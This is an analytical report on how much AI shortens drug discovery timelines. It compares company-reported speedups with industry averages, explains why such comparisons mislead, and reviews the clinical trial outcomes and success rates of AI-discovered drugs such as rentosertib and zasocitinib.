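*Recursion Pharmaceuticals*, an investor newsletter article by Linares, gives similar but second-hand figures for Recursion. The company reportedly takes about 17 months and 330 compounds to move a molecule towards the clinic, against industry figures of more than 40 months and 2,500 to 5,000 compounds. If this is right, Recursion makes 8 to 15 times fewer compounds than usual but is only about 2.4 times as fast. It also makes nearly five times as many compounds per programme as Insilico's average but takes only four months longer. The number of compounds is evidently a poor guide to how long a project takes.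 Chemists make compounds in batches, and a batch of 40 doesn't take four times as long as a batch of ten if more people or machines work on it, so the number of successive batches matters more.

### What large drug companies reported in 2026

Older companies can compare their current projects with their own earlier ones. In November 2026, senior scientists at seven of them (GSK, Bristol Myers Squibb, Novartis, Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk, AstraZeneca and Sanofi) described their use of AI to Reuters. At some of these companies, AI had cut the time needed to produce new molecules and move them into the clinic by as much as half, according to the Reuters story, which Ya Libnan published as *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026).

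The most useful figure comes from Fiona Marshall, head of biomedical research at Novartis, who said the average time from the start of a project to a drug candidate had fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years. That is 1.5 to 2 times as fast. This is a better comparison than one between a start-up and an industry average, because the same company presumably applies similar standards to its candidates before and after. But Marshall did not say how many projects the average covers, which years it compares or whether it includes abandoned projects. Novartis may also have changed its staffing or its choice of diseases over that time. The company's own account, *Smarter decisions at scale* (July 2026), attributes faster progress to fewer rounds of design and shorter cycles but gives no durations.

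Comparing projects with and without AI at the same company over the same period would be better still, but may no longer be practical. Sharon Barr of AstraZeneca told Reuters that the company uses AI in every part of its pipeline, which leaves only older projects for a comparison without AI.

Individual projects at Novartis show where the time might be going. *Here's how AI is reshaping drug discovery* (Marshall, 2026) describes one on Huntington's disease, in which the company wanted a molecule that could be taken as a pill, reach the brain and attach a harmful protein to the cell's waste-disposal system. Novartis's software designed 15 million possible compounds and predicted properties such as how well each would enter the brain. Chemists then worked with about 60 in the laboratory instead of making thousands. They found a promising core structure, but it still needed optimisation, so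 reaching a drug candidate will take more than 60 compounds.

In a project on an inherited kidney disease, Novartis used simulations of diseased cells, genetic data and the scientific literature to pick several dozen genes as possible targets. It tested them in miniature kidneys grown in a dish and had five promising targets in under a year. If Novartis counts a project as starting when it chooses a target, as is common, Marshall's average excludes all of this work, and AI could save years at this stage without changing the figure she gave to Reuters.

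Matt Truppo, who leads computational research at Sanofi, expects AI to shorten early discovery by 20% to 25% within two years and perhaps by half within five, across more than 100 programmes. That would make early discovery 1.25 to 1.33 times as fast within two years and perhaps twice as fast within five. Truppo expects the gains to come first in the diseases where Sanofi has the most data of its own, because the models quickly break down without training data. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a review of the field, cites estimates of a 30% to 50% reduction, which are also projections.

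Novo Nordisk reported on a narrower part of the work, the cycles in which chemists design, make and test a set of compounds, then use the results to design the next set. The company says AI has reduced the number of cycles from around eight to three, and the length of each from eight weeks to four. If the cycles don't overlap, work that took about 64 weeks now takes 12, a stage speedup of about 5.3.

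| Record | Period measured | Without AI | With AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants' selection of programmes, 2022 | Discovery and preclinical work | 5–6 years | Under 4 years | At least 1.25–1.5 |
| Insilico, 22 candidates | Project start to candidate | 2.5–4 or 3–6 years | About 13 months | 2.3–5.5 |
| Recursion, according to Linares | Moving a molecule towards the clinic | Over 40 months | About 17 months | About 2.4 |
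| Novartis | Project start to candidate | 3 years | 18–24 months | 1.5–2 |
| Sanofi, forecast for 2028 | Early discovery | Present duration | 20–25% less | 1.25–1.33 |
| Novo Nordisk | Design cycles only | About 64 weeks | About 12 weeks | 5.3 |

### Why a fivefold speedup in design saves half the time at most

Novo's 5.3-fold speedup comes from two changes. Going from eight cycles to three makes the work 2.7 times as fast, and halving the length of each cycle doubles that. Better predictions are the most natural explanation for the drop in the number of cycles, since a team that chooses better compounds needs fewer attempts. The shorter cycles are harder to attribute to AI alone. Most of a cycle is spent making and testing compounds, and a company can speed up both with more chemists, better contractors or more automation. Robert Plenge, the head of research at Bristol Myers Squibb, described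 connecting AI models to laboratory automation as his company's next step.

The 5.3 also covers only part of the route to the clinic, while the Reuters story's saving of up to half covers the whole route. The faster cycles save 52 weeks, and what share of the total that is depends on how long everything else takes. The table subtracts the 52 weeks from three possible durations of the early work.

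| Original duration | Share spent on design cycles | New duration | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 62% | 1 year | 2.0 |
| 3 years (Novartis's former average to a candidate) | 41% | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 5.5 years (Paul and colleagues, target to first human dose) | 22% | 4.5 years | 1.2 |

Faster cycles alone could halve the total only if the cycles had taken up 62% of the original time. That is possible for a company whose early work took only two years. With Novartis's three years, the same saving leaves two years, the upper end of what Marshall reported. Novartis and Novo are different companies and the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that a fivefold speedup in the cycles is compatible with a much smaller one overall.

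Better software can save little more time within the cycles themselves. If Novo's chemists found the right compound in a single four-week cycle, they would save another eight weeks, on top of the 52 they have already saved. Most of the remaining time goes to validating the target, running animal studies, and working out how to manufacture the drug and turn it into a form people can take. *Accelerated drug development using a digital formulator* describes this manufacturing work as now a key step on the critical path to approval, the chain of tasks that determines when the whole project can finish. Some of it has to happen before the first human dose, because the trial needs a reliable supply of the drug.

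Novo's figures may also overstate the time saved. Chemists often start on the next set of compounds before they have all the results from the last one, so eight cycles of eight weeks may have taken less than 64 weeks. The company may also have been describing its best projects, while Marshall gave an average.

Other reasons for the gap leave more room for improvement. A two-year project that reached a candidate in late 2026 began in 2024, and its first cycles relied on the software of that time. Company averages will therefore trail the tools for a few years, which fits Truppo's forecast of a larger saving later. Teams may also use the extra time to make a better drug. Marshall writes that chemists must balance 20 or 30 properties at once, and that improving one often spoils another. A team that could stop after three cycles might run a fourth to make a compound safer, or it might take on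 a harder disease from the start. Either choice would reduce the measured saving even though AI had helped.

The average time to reach a drug candidate also misses one way AI could save a lot of time. Novartis trained models on more than 30 years of its own laboratory and clinical studies to predict which compounds would harm the heart. In one programme, the models flagged some otherwise promising molecules, and laboratory tests confirmed the danger. If the company had taken one of those molecules forward, it could have spent months on safety studies before having to return to the chemistry. Avoiding that delay doesn't shorten the time to the first candidate, and extra checks might lengthen it slightly. The benefit would appear only in a record that follows every project, including the failures, from its start to the first human dose.

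## Why comparisons with industry averages can mislead

In February 2021 Insilico announced that it had taken rentosertib from an initial idea to just before human trials in less than 18 months. Kahn's report on the announcement compared this with a process that often takes more than four years. Four years is 2.7 times as long as 18 months, but this ratio measures the effect of AI only if the same company, working on the same problem without AI, would have needed four years. A programme can be faster than the industry average for many reasons other than AI.

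### Where the averages come from

Analysts most often use the figures of Paul and colleagues for comparison, including their 4.5 years from target to candidate. Kimmitt and Vieira (2020) explain in their literature review, *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D*, that these figures are assumptions in a model. Paul's team at Eli Lilly based them on the company's own records and on data from the Pharmaceutical Benchmarking Forum on 13 large companies. The forum's members pool confidential data to compare their performance, and KMR Group's *Pharmaceutical Benchmarking Forum’s 15th Anniversary* (2012) describes them as most of the world's largest biopharmaceutical companies. The 4.5-year figure therefore describes large companies no later than the 2000s, while Insilico was a start-up working a decade or more later.

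The Pharmaceutical Benchmarking Forum's *Annual R&D General Metrics Study Highlights New Success Rate and Cycle Time* (2012) put the full process at 13.7 years, close to Paul and colleagues' 13.5. Both figures rest largely on the forum's data, so their agreement adds little evidence that either is accurate.

Newer averages exist, but outsiders can't easily check them. WCG, the clinical research company that now runs KMR's benchmarking, sells the *2024 R&D Insights & Analytics Report*, which includes a section on durations. Public data on the early stages are scarce, and Kimmitt and Vieira list the length of discovery and preclinical work among the main gaps in the literature. Similarly, Simoens and Huys found in *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (2021) that researchers generally have no discovery costs for a specific medicine and have to divide up company-wide totals.

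Averages also change over time, with or without AI. Kimmitt and Vieira cite work by the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, who found that drugs took an average of 31.2 months to go from first synthesis to first human testing. An earlier study had found an average of 52.0 months. A company that matched the newer average would have looked 1.7 times as fast as the industry if it compared itself with the older one. The drugs behind the newer figure entered human testing in 2007 or earlier, so today's AI did not cause the improvement.

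The median drug development time recently rose from 8.4 to 9.3 years within five years, according to Evaluate's *Introducing the Pipeline-to-Patient Productivity Index (P3i)*. A company that stayed at 8.4 years would have ended that period 1.1 times as fast as the industry median, even though its own speed had not changed.

Even a single firm can publish two different averages for the time from nominating a drug candidate to launching the drug. The management consultancy McKinsey gives about 12 years in *Fast to first-in-human* and about a decade in *Operational excellence in biopharma research and early development*. The stages after candidate selection add up to nine years in Paul and colleagues' figures.

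Insilico Medicine has changed its baseline. Its drug candidate rentosertib shows a 2.7-fold speedup against a baseline of four years, but only 1.7-fold against 2.5 years, the low end of the range the company gave in 2025. The shorter baseline makes the speedup look smaller, so the change seems to reflect the lack of an agreed figure more than an attempt to exaggerate.

Even an accurate average hides how much ordinary projects vary. *Insights into early stage of antibiotic development in small- and medium-sized enterprises* reports a survey in which four companies had finished lead optimisation. One took less than a year, one took between one and two years, and two took between two and four. Paul and colleagues, the standard comparator, allowed two years for this stage, so the quickest company took less than half that time. Four companies are too few to describe an industry, but they show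 how easily one programme can differ widely from the average. Moon, Vieira and Kimmitt (2020), in *Do costs, timeframes and attrition rates differ...*, advise caution in comparing any single product or organisation with an average, because the two can differ for many legitimate reasons.

### Start and end points

*Net present value approaches for drug discovery* sets out a common convention in which discovery begins once researchers have identified and validated a target and ends when Phase I begins. Insilico's 18 months run from the search for a target to the announcement of a candidate, so they both start and end earlier than the period the convention defines.

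Most companies already have a target when they officially start a programme, and the work they did beforehand can greatly affect the comparison. A company might spend a year studying a protein and developing tests for it, then open a programme that reaches a candidate in 18 months. It would look 2.7 times as fast as an industry average of four years that includes such preparation. If the first year is counted, the company took 30 months and was 1.6 times as fast.

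The end point is just as easy to shift. McKinsey estimates that companies typically take 8 to 11 months from nominating a candidate to selecting and approving it. A company that says it "has a candidate" could therefore have either nominated one or approved one. If the 18 months ended at nomination and the four years at approval, a fair comparison would add 8 to 11 months to the 18, and the speedup would fall from 2.7 times to about 1.7 or 1.8.

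Insilico does not seem to have saved much time by naming rentosertib on thin evidence, because that should have made the next stage longer. The company chose the compound in December 2020, two months before the announcement that marked the end of the 18 months. The first human dose came 11 months after that choice, slightly less time than Paul and colleagues allowed for that stage.

How fast those 11 months seem depends on the figure they are compared with. Besides Paul and colleagues' 12 months, Kimmitt and Vieira cite Pammolli and colleagues' median of 19 months for preclinical work in 2010–2013 and Davis and colleagues' 2.8 years for drugs other than vaccines.

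| Comparator for rentosertib's 11 months from candidate to first human dose | Months | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues, preclinical safety studies | 12 | 1.1 |
| McKinsey, approved candidate to human trials | 13–15 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Pammolli and colleagues, preclinical work | 19 | 1.7 |
| McKinsey, nominated candidate to human trials | 21–26 | 1.9–2.4 |
| Davis and colleagues, preclinical work | 34 | 3.1 |

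The same 11 months can look ordinary or three times as fast as usual, depending on which industry average is used. Much of the difference between the averages probably comes from the word "preclinical", which can mean everything before human trials or only the safety studies at the end. The longer averages may include work that Paul and colleagues count as lead optimisation.

Press reports can add to the confusion. Kahn's article said the drug was on the cusp of human trials at the end of the 18 months, but the first human dose came in November 2021, nine months after the announcement. *InSilico Shares Details on AI-Generated Drug Candidate* makes a better-matched comparison, between the 30 months rentosertib spent in discovery and preclinical stages up to Phase I and an average of about six years. On those figures, the programme was 2.4 times as fast as average, not far below the 2.7 in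 the 2021 comparison.

### Finished and announced programmes

Suppose a company that uses no AI starts ten programmes on the same day. They take 18, 24, 30, 36, 42, 48, 54, 66, 78 and 84 months to reach a candidate, an average of 48 months. After 36 months, four have finished, with an average of 27 months. An observer who compared those four with the 48-month average would conclude that the company was 1.8 times as fast as normal. If the company publicised only its quickest programme, it could truthfully report 18 months against an average of 48, even though it had not become any faster.

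Rentosertib was not Insilico's best case, but even the average for all 22 candidates leaves out abandoned projects, which can take up a lot of time. In Paul and colleagues' model, 80% of projects find a hit, 75% of those produce a lead, and 85% of those get through lead optimisation, so about 51% reach a candidate. The three stages take 1, 1.5 and 2 years, so a successful project takes 4.5 years. If a failed project uses up the full duration of the stage in which it fails, the average project takes 1 + 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.4 years. Dividing by 0.51 gives about 6.7 years of project time for each candidate.

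If an AI company's projects all last 18 months but only one in four produces a candidate, the company needs six years of project time per candidate, hardly less than in Paul and colleagues' model. By running four projects at once, it could expect a candidate after 18 months, which is what matters to someone waiting for the drug. But each candidate would take almost as much work as in the model, so the same budget would produce few extra candidates.

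Leaving out failures doesn't always make a company look faster. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* reports that successful drugs moved through the stages more quickly than failed ones, but Kimmitt and Vieira describe two studies of human trials with different results. In one, successful drugs spent less time in Phases I and II but more in Phase III. In the other, Phase II trials ended 8.1 months earlier for candidates that went no further. Including quick failures would lower the average time, so a company that stopped bad projects early would look faster. Leaving out programmes because they are slow or unfinished always makes a company look faster.

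### Familiar targets

The management consultants who reconstructed AI companies' pipelines in 2022 found that more than 60% of the disclosed targets were enzymes, such as kinases. A high proportion of the rest belonged to other well-known classes, such as the family of receptors that includes DSP-1181's serotonin receptor. The 20 largest drug companies had a more even mix of established and emerging classes. The consultants could find detailed target information for only about a quarter of the AI companies' programmes, so the true proportions could be quite different.

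A company can look faster than average just because more of its targets are familiar. Suppose every company needs three years to reach a candidate for a familiar target and six for an unfamiliar one. A large company with half its projects on each type of target averages 4.5 years, the same as Paul and colleagues' figure. A start-up with 90% familiar targets averages 3.3 years and looks 1.4 times as fast, even if the two companies use identical methods.

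Those durations are invented, but the choice of disease does make a large difference to how long human trials take. In one study that Kimmitt and Vieira cite, successful HIV drugs spent an average of 21.6 months in Phase II, and successful Alzheimer's drugs spent 46.1 months. A company that worked only on HIV would have been 2.1 times as fast in Phase II as one that worked only on Alzheimer's, mostly because of how those diseases progress and how doctors measure them.

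The consultants suggested that AI companies chose familiar targets to reduce their risk and prove that their software worked. Some well-known targets also have plenty of data to learn from and unsolved problems that suit AI, such as how to block one kinase without blocking related ones. A speedup on familiar targets could therefore be real and still not carry over to targets with little data.

A target's class is also a crude guide to its difficulty. TNIK, for example, involved fairly conventional chemistry but risky biology. The consultants also found exceptions to the general pattern. For the newer protein targets SHP2, WRN and MALT1, compounds designed with AI were among the first to reach human trials or the studies that precede them.

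### Speed without AI

Contract laboratories, quick decisions, ample money and parallel work can all shorten a programme. McKinsey's *Fast to first-in-human* estimates that companies can get from nominating a candidate to human trials in 12 to 15 months instead of the usual 21 to 26, which is about 1.7 times as fast.

Most of the changes McKinsey recommends are organisational. Companies can spend money earlier and run steps in parallel instead of in sequence, at the risk of losing some of that money if the compound later fails. They can have fewer committees review each decision, agree terms with suppliers in advance instead of inviting bids for every project, and draft documents for regulators before all the results are in. Some delays seem needless. Moving a drug substance to the site that will turn it into a product can take months if the company applies the strict procedures designed for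 commercial manufacturing, and teams often wait for results that would not have changed their decision.

The estimate doesn't isolate the effect of management, because McKinsey's recommendations also include automation, digital models and some AI. McKinsey, which sells advice to drug companies, cites only its own analysis as the source. Even so, a small start-up already does many of the things McKinsey recommends. It has few committees and, like Insilico, can have several contractors working at once. Large companies have tried to imitate this. *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015) describes Chorus, a small, operationally independent unit inside Eli Lilly that takes compounds from candidate selection to the first evidence that they work in patients.

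As a rough calculation, if good organisation also made the search for a candidate 1.7 times as fast, and the effects multiply, everything else, including AI, would account for a factor of only about 1.6 in a programme 2.7 times as fast as average. Nobody has shown that McKinsey's figure of 1.7 applies to discovery, where there may be fewer committees to remove, so the real contribution of organisation could be larger or smaller.

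Higher spending looks like a weaker explanation for rentosertib. Insilico's chief executive told Kahn that the company spent less than $2.7 million on the programme, a small fraction of the usual cost. The figure presumably excludes the cost of building the software, but it suggests that Insilico did not simply outspend its competitors.

Money and urgency mattered much more in one of the fastest conventional programmes, Pfizer's nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in the COVID-19 treatment Paxlovid. Pfizer started the project in March 2020, first made the compound that July and gave it to the first volunteer in February 2021, about 11 months after the start. The United States regulator authorised it for emergency use in December 2021. Rentosertib took 27 months to reach its first human dose, 18 of them before the candidate was announced and nine after, so nirmatrelvir was about 2.5 times as fast.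 Paul and colleagues' figures give 5.5 years for the same stages, six times as long as nirmatrelvir took. Nirmatrelvir also went from first synthesis to first human dose in about seven months, less than a quarter of DiMasi and colleagues' average of 31.2 months.

Pfizer had a large head start on nirmatrelvir. The drug blocks an enzyme that the COVID-19 virus needs to copy itself, and Pfizer had already designed a compound against a very similar enzyme in the SARS virus during the 2002–2003 outbreak. The company could also put many chemists on the project and pay for manufacturing before it knew whether the drug worked. Its scientists used computer modelling, as most drug companies do, but few people would call nirmatrelvir an AI-discovered drug. If a start-up with an AI platform had done the same thing, it could have accurately reported a sixfold speedup over the industry average.

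Nirmatrelvir was developed during the pandemic, so it is a poor guide to how fast conventional companies usually work. But it shows that a programme can beat the average by more than rentosertib did without AI being the main reason. Insilico's best counterargument is that it produced 22 candidates, in about 13 months each, rather than one exceptional project. Luck or an emergency can't easily explain so many fast projects, but good contractors, quick decisions and well-chosen targets would help every one of them.

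### What counts as AI-discovered

Anyone making a comparison also has to decide which programmes count as AI. That can be hard, as it is for zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and the Japanese company Takeda now owns. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation that drug companies already knew as a target. In December 2025 Reuters called the drug "AI-crafted" in a headline, and Heap, speaking for its developers, told Dermatology Times that the team had expected its strong binding because of its "AI design features".

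Nimbus itself is more cautious. Its head of research and development, Peter Tummino, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Drugs discovered or designed with AI, tracked in the clinic*, the company assessed more than 13,000 compounds by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, which calculates how strongly a molecule should bind from the forces between atoms. *Current status of computational approaches for small molecule drug discovery* presents Nimbus's work on TYK2 with the software company Schrödinger as an example of computer-aided design based on the protein's structure.

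For decades, chemists have used protein structures and simulations to design drugs. If all such work counts as AI, then many of the projects behind the old industry averages used AI too, so those averages don't represent drug discovery without it. If only recent machine learning counts, zasocitinib is a borderline case, because its designers used both machine learning and the older methods. Either definition could work, as long as the same one applies to both sides of the comparison.

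The number of AI drugs in clinical trials depends on how they are defined. IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 analysis that found 117 AI-enabled drugs had entered human trials, and other publications that estimate more than 173 AI-designed programmes in clinical development. Each publisher used its own classification, and nobody has reconciled the lists. An average over the shorter list could differ substantially from an average over the longer one.

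The label "AI-discovered" is most misleading when people apply it after they know whether the drug succeeded. Companies and journalists have an obvious reason to call a successful drug AI-discovered, but much less reason to check whether AI helped find a drug that failed. Even if people applied the label consistently, AI might have done little to speed up the development of a drug that carries it. A drug would get the same label whether software saved two weeks or two years in choosing the molecule.

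### A fair comparison

The most reliable test would assign drug programmes at random. A company would pair targets of similar difficulty and toss a coin to decide which of each pair gets the AI tools. Both teams would work in the same years, with similar budgets and the same contractors. Before starting, each would register the date, what it already knew about the target, what the AI would do and which studies a compound must pass to count as a candidate. Sponsors of clinical trials already register their plans in advance.

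The company would then publish the results of all the programmes, including those it abandoned, and follow them at least to the first human dose. The calculation can include unfinished programmes. If one has been running for 40 months, standard statistical methods can count its duration as at least 40 months.

If durations vary as much as in the ten-programme example, a randomised trial with about 25 programmes in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speedup at the usual level of statistical significance. About nine in each group would be enough to detect a twofold speedup, and careful pairing could reduce both numbers. A large drug company could manage this, though it would have to withhold its best tools from half of the teams for several years. A simpler study could pair existing projects by target, year and company without random assignment, but teams might have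 chosen to use AI on the projects that already looked easiest.

None of the widely quoted figures for Insilico, Recursion or Novartis comes from a comparison of this kind. Novartis comes closest by comparing its own averages before and after it adopted AI, but those averages cover different years. In 2026, Insilico introduced a standardised test based partly on its own finished programmes. Outside AI models are given the decisions that lead from a first hit to a drug candidate, and Insilico scores their answers against those of experts. The test can show which model makes better decisions, but it does not measure how many months a laboratory saves by following them.

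Data can be hard to get even for a simpler comparison, as Moon and colleagues found when they tried to learn whether non-profit organisations develop medicines faster or more slowly than companies do. Of the 48 organisations they contacted, 23 did not respond, 12 declined and 13 took part in some way. Only eight supplied figures, covering 83 products, and only two of those organisations used the requested format. Some organisations refused to share their data, and the researchers suspected that some feared an unfavourable comparison with industry benchmarks. The researchers treated their results as hypotheses to test on a larger dataset.

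AI companies that have raised money by promising speed have even more to lose from such a comparison. The benchmarking firms may be better placed to make one, since large drug companies already give them confidential data on individual projects. They would also need to record which projects used AI, when and for what, and their members would have to agree to publish the results.

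## What happened to AI-discovered drugs in human trials

Most of a drug's development comes after the first human dose, and about nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach the market. AI could bring medicines to patients sooner by shortening the trials or by improving the drugs that enter them. So far, AI-discovered drugs seem to pass Phase I more often than other drugs. They have no clear advantage in Phase II, and there is little evidence that their trials are shorter.

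### Rentosertib after the first human dose

Insilico took 18 months to find rentosertib and 27 months to give it to a volunteer. It then took another 58 months to reach the first Phase III patient.

| Event | Date | Months since first human dose |
|---|---|---|
| First human dose (microdose) | November 2021 | 0 |
| Phase I begins | February 2022 | 3 |
| Phase II dosing begins | 2023 | 14–25 |
| Journal publishes Phase IIa results | June 2025 | 43 |
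| First Phase III patient | September 2026 | 58 |
| Main Phase III results (registry's estimate) | October 2029 | 95 |

Insilico ran Phase I trials in New Zealand and China, and Ren and colleagues report that the two gave similar results on safety and on how the body handles the drug. The Phase IIa trial randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, and the rate of side effects was similar in every group.

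The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a deep breath, which falls as the lungs scar. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients who took the top dose, 60 mg once a day, and fell by 20.3 mL in patients on placebo.

IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the top dose. That interval is for the change within the group, but the group's advantage over placebo, 118.7 mL, is more important. If the placebo average was about as uncertain, which is likely because the groups had 17 and 18 patients, the interval for the advantage runs from just below zero to about 240 mL. The result is promising, but chance could still explain it.

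Only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the top dose of rentosertib completed the treatment, compared with 88% on placebo (Buntz, 2025, *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*). Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking the approved drug nintedanib. Patients on the top dose who took neither of the standard drugs gained more, 187.8 mL on average, but they were only some of the 18 patients on that dose. The researchers cited the small groups, the short follow-up and the recruitment of only people living in China as limitations.

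The Phase III trial will treat about 320 patients at 47 centres in China with either rentosertib or placebo for 52 weeks. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that one of the lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well. That would be between September 2029 and September 2030, though the early end of that range is before the registry's estimated date for the main results.

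Rentosertib has moved through its trials at an ordinary pace. It took 4.6 years from the start of Phase I to the first Phase III patient. Paul and colleagues allowed 4.0 years for Phases I and II, and drugs approved in 2011–2020 took 5.9 years, 1.3 times as long as rentosertib. Before the first human dose, rentosertib's development had been 2.4 times as fast as Paul and colleagues' figures.

Little of the 58 months was spent waiting for the drug to work, since treatment in Phase IIa lasted only 12 weeks, about 5% of the total. At least 17 months passed between the first Phase II dose and the published results, and another 15 before the first Phase III patient. In that time Insilico and its partners had to recruit patients, analyse the data, plan the next trial and get permission to run it. Phase III should take about 37 months to produce its main results, with 12 months of treatment for each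 patient and about two years for recruitment and analysis.

### Zasocitinib and the first possible approval

No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when AIAIAI.FYI last checked its list, on 18 November 2026. The FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to find a drug, so this claim depends on how the people who keep such lists define "AI-discovered".

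Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is the candidate closest to approval, although its discoverers dispute the label "AI-discovered". In two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA has accepted Takeda's application for priority review, and Takeda expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027. The European regulator is also reviewing the drug.

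Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, so approval early in 2027 would come six to seven years later. Paul and colleagues' figures give nine years from candidate to approval, which would make zasocitinib roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. Psoriasis trials can be quick because doctors can see within weeks whether the skin has cleared. The drug's large effect must have helped too, whether or not AI was responsible for it.

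### The number of drugs in trials

If AI makes discovery faster, more AI-discovered drugs should eventually enter trials. In *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues counted 117 drugs from 63 companies. The Reuters story in Ya Libnan put the count at 129 drugs from 69 companies by March 2026. Most were still in early trials.

Reuters dates the first count to about eight months before the second, which would mean the number rose by 10%, or one or two drugs a month. But IntuitionLabs gives the first count, of 117, a cut-off date of 1 December 2025. That is three or four months before March, and would mean a rise of three or four drugs a month. Either way, there was no sudden jump. Waqas Haque, who led the count, told Reuters that a sharp rise is likely within three years, but did not expect the drugs to win approval any faster, because human trials and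 regulators would still hold them up.

The median company in the count of 117 was 6.5 years old when its first drug entered Phase I, so the drugs that entered trials by 2025 mostly came from companies founded before 2020.

### Success rates

Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published the first industry-wide analysis of success rates in 2024. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI companies and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development* reports that 24 had completed Phase I by December 2023 and that 21 of those (87.5%) had succeeded. The BCG team rounded this rate to a range of 80% to 90%. Only ten had completed Phase II, and *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that four of them succeeded.

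The newest figures come from IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials and sells data on them. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares AI-enabled programmes with other programmes at small drug companies. In the most recent three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I, a substantially higher rate than the others. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few programmes had gone through Phase III to compare.

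Estimates of the normal success rate differ by nearly as much as the supposed effect of AI. BCG used 40% to 65% for Phase I and about 40% for Phase II. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the research firm PitchBook put the Phase II average at 29%, and so presented the same four successes out of ten as an improvement. The FDA's guide to drug development, cited by AIAIAI.FYI, says about 70% of drugs move on from Phase I and about 33% from Phase II.

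| Group | Phase I success | Phase II success |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs, BCG, to December 2023 | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 95% confidence interval for the BCG figures | 68–97% | 12–74% |
| AI-enabled programmes at small companies, IQVIA | 75% | On par with similar programmes |
| Normal rate, BCG | 40–65% | About 40% |
| Normal rate, PitchBook | 40–65% | 29% |
| Normal rate, FDA | About 70% | About 33% |

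If AI-discovered drugs had the FDA's 70% chance of passing Phase I, at least 21 of the 24 in BCG's count would succeed about 4% of the time. With a 65% chance, that would happen about 1% of the time. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole Phase I result. The confidence interval for Phase II, calculated here from BCG's counts, runs from less than half the usual success rate to nearly twice it. Researchers would need about 140 completed Phase II programmes to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 40% from one of 29%.

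Even the counts are uncertain. BCG found ten drugs that had completed Phase II by the end of 2023, but two years later Haque and colleagues found only eight, so they must have counted different drugs or defined completion differently. If BCG had counted three of its 21 Phase I successes as failures, its success rate would have been 75%, the same as IQVIA's.

The best explanation for the difference between the phases is that Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II also tests whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI has become good at designing well-behaved molecules but has not yet made it easier to know which targets matter. This fits IQVIA's data, in which the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target, and fewer used it to find the target.

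But an advantage in Phase I might come from the choice of projects rather than better design. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology and kinds of chemistry that are less likely to cause safety problems. IQVIA's comparison matches programmes by company size, which doesn't address this objection.

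BCG's count also includes existing drugs for which AI found a new use. Such drugs dominated the AI pipeline before 2020 and still made up around 15% of it in 2023. Many had already been through safety trials, so they should pass Phase I more easily than new compounds. It would help to know how many of the 21 successes were repurposed drugs.

Even if the advantage is real, its effect on speed is indirect. Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* reports that the BCG team projected a drug's chance of getting through every phase would rise from 5–10% to 9–18%. This matches a rise in the Phase I rate from 50% to 90% with the other rates unchanged. Companies would then need 6 to 11 drugs in trials for each approval, instead of 10 to 20. The industry could produce nearly twice as many medicines from the same number of attempts, but each successful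 drug would spend just as long in trials.

### Failures and discontinuations

Several of the best-known AI-discovered drugs have already been dropped from human trials. The table draws mainly on IntuitionLabs. It includes SGR-2921, which, like zasocitinib, was discovered partly through physics-based simulation.

| Drug and company | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia and Sumitomo) | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Dropped after Phase I, January 2022 |
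| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Eczema | Safe, but did not improve itch or inflammation in Phase IIa, April 2023 |
| EXS-21546 (Exscientia) | Cancer | Stopped in October 2023 over doubts that a safe dose would be effective |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Safe in Phase II with little evidence of benefit, dropped in May 2025 |
| SGR-2921 (Schrödinger) | Blood cancer | Stopped in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths in Phase I |
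| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) | Missed its main goal in an early trial |

DSP-1181 spent about two years in Phase I, twice as long as the exploratory research that made it famous. Sumitomo reported that the drug failed to meet the trial's criteria. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes its safety profile as favourable. Both could be true, because a Phase I trial also measures things such as how much of a drug reaches the blood. Exscientia's chief executive, Andrew Hopkins, said that his company had only designed the molecule and that Sumitomo made the clinical decisions.

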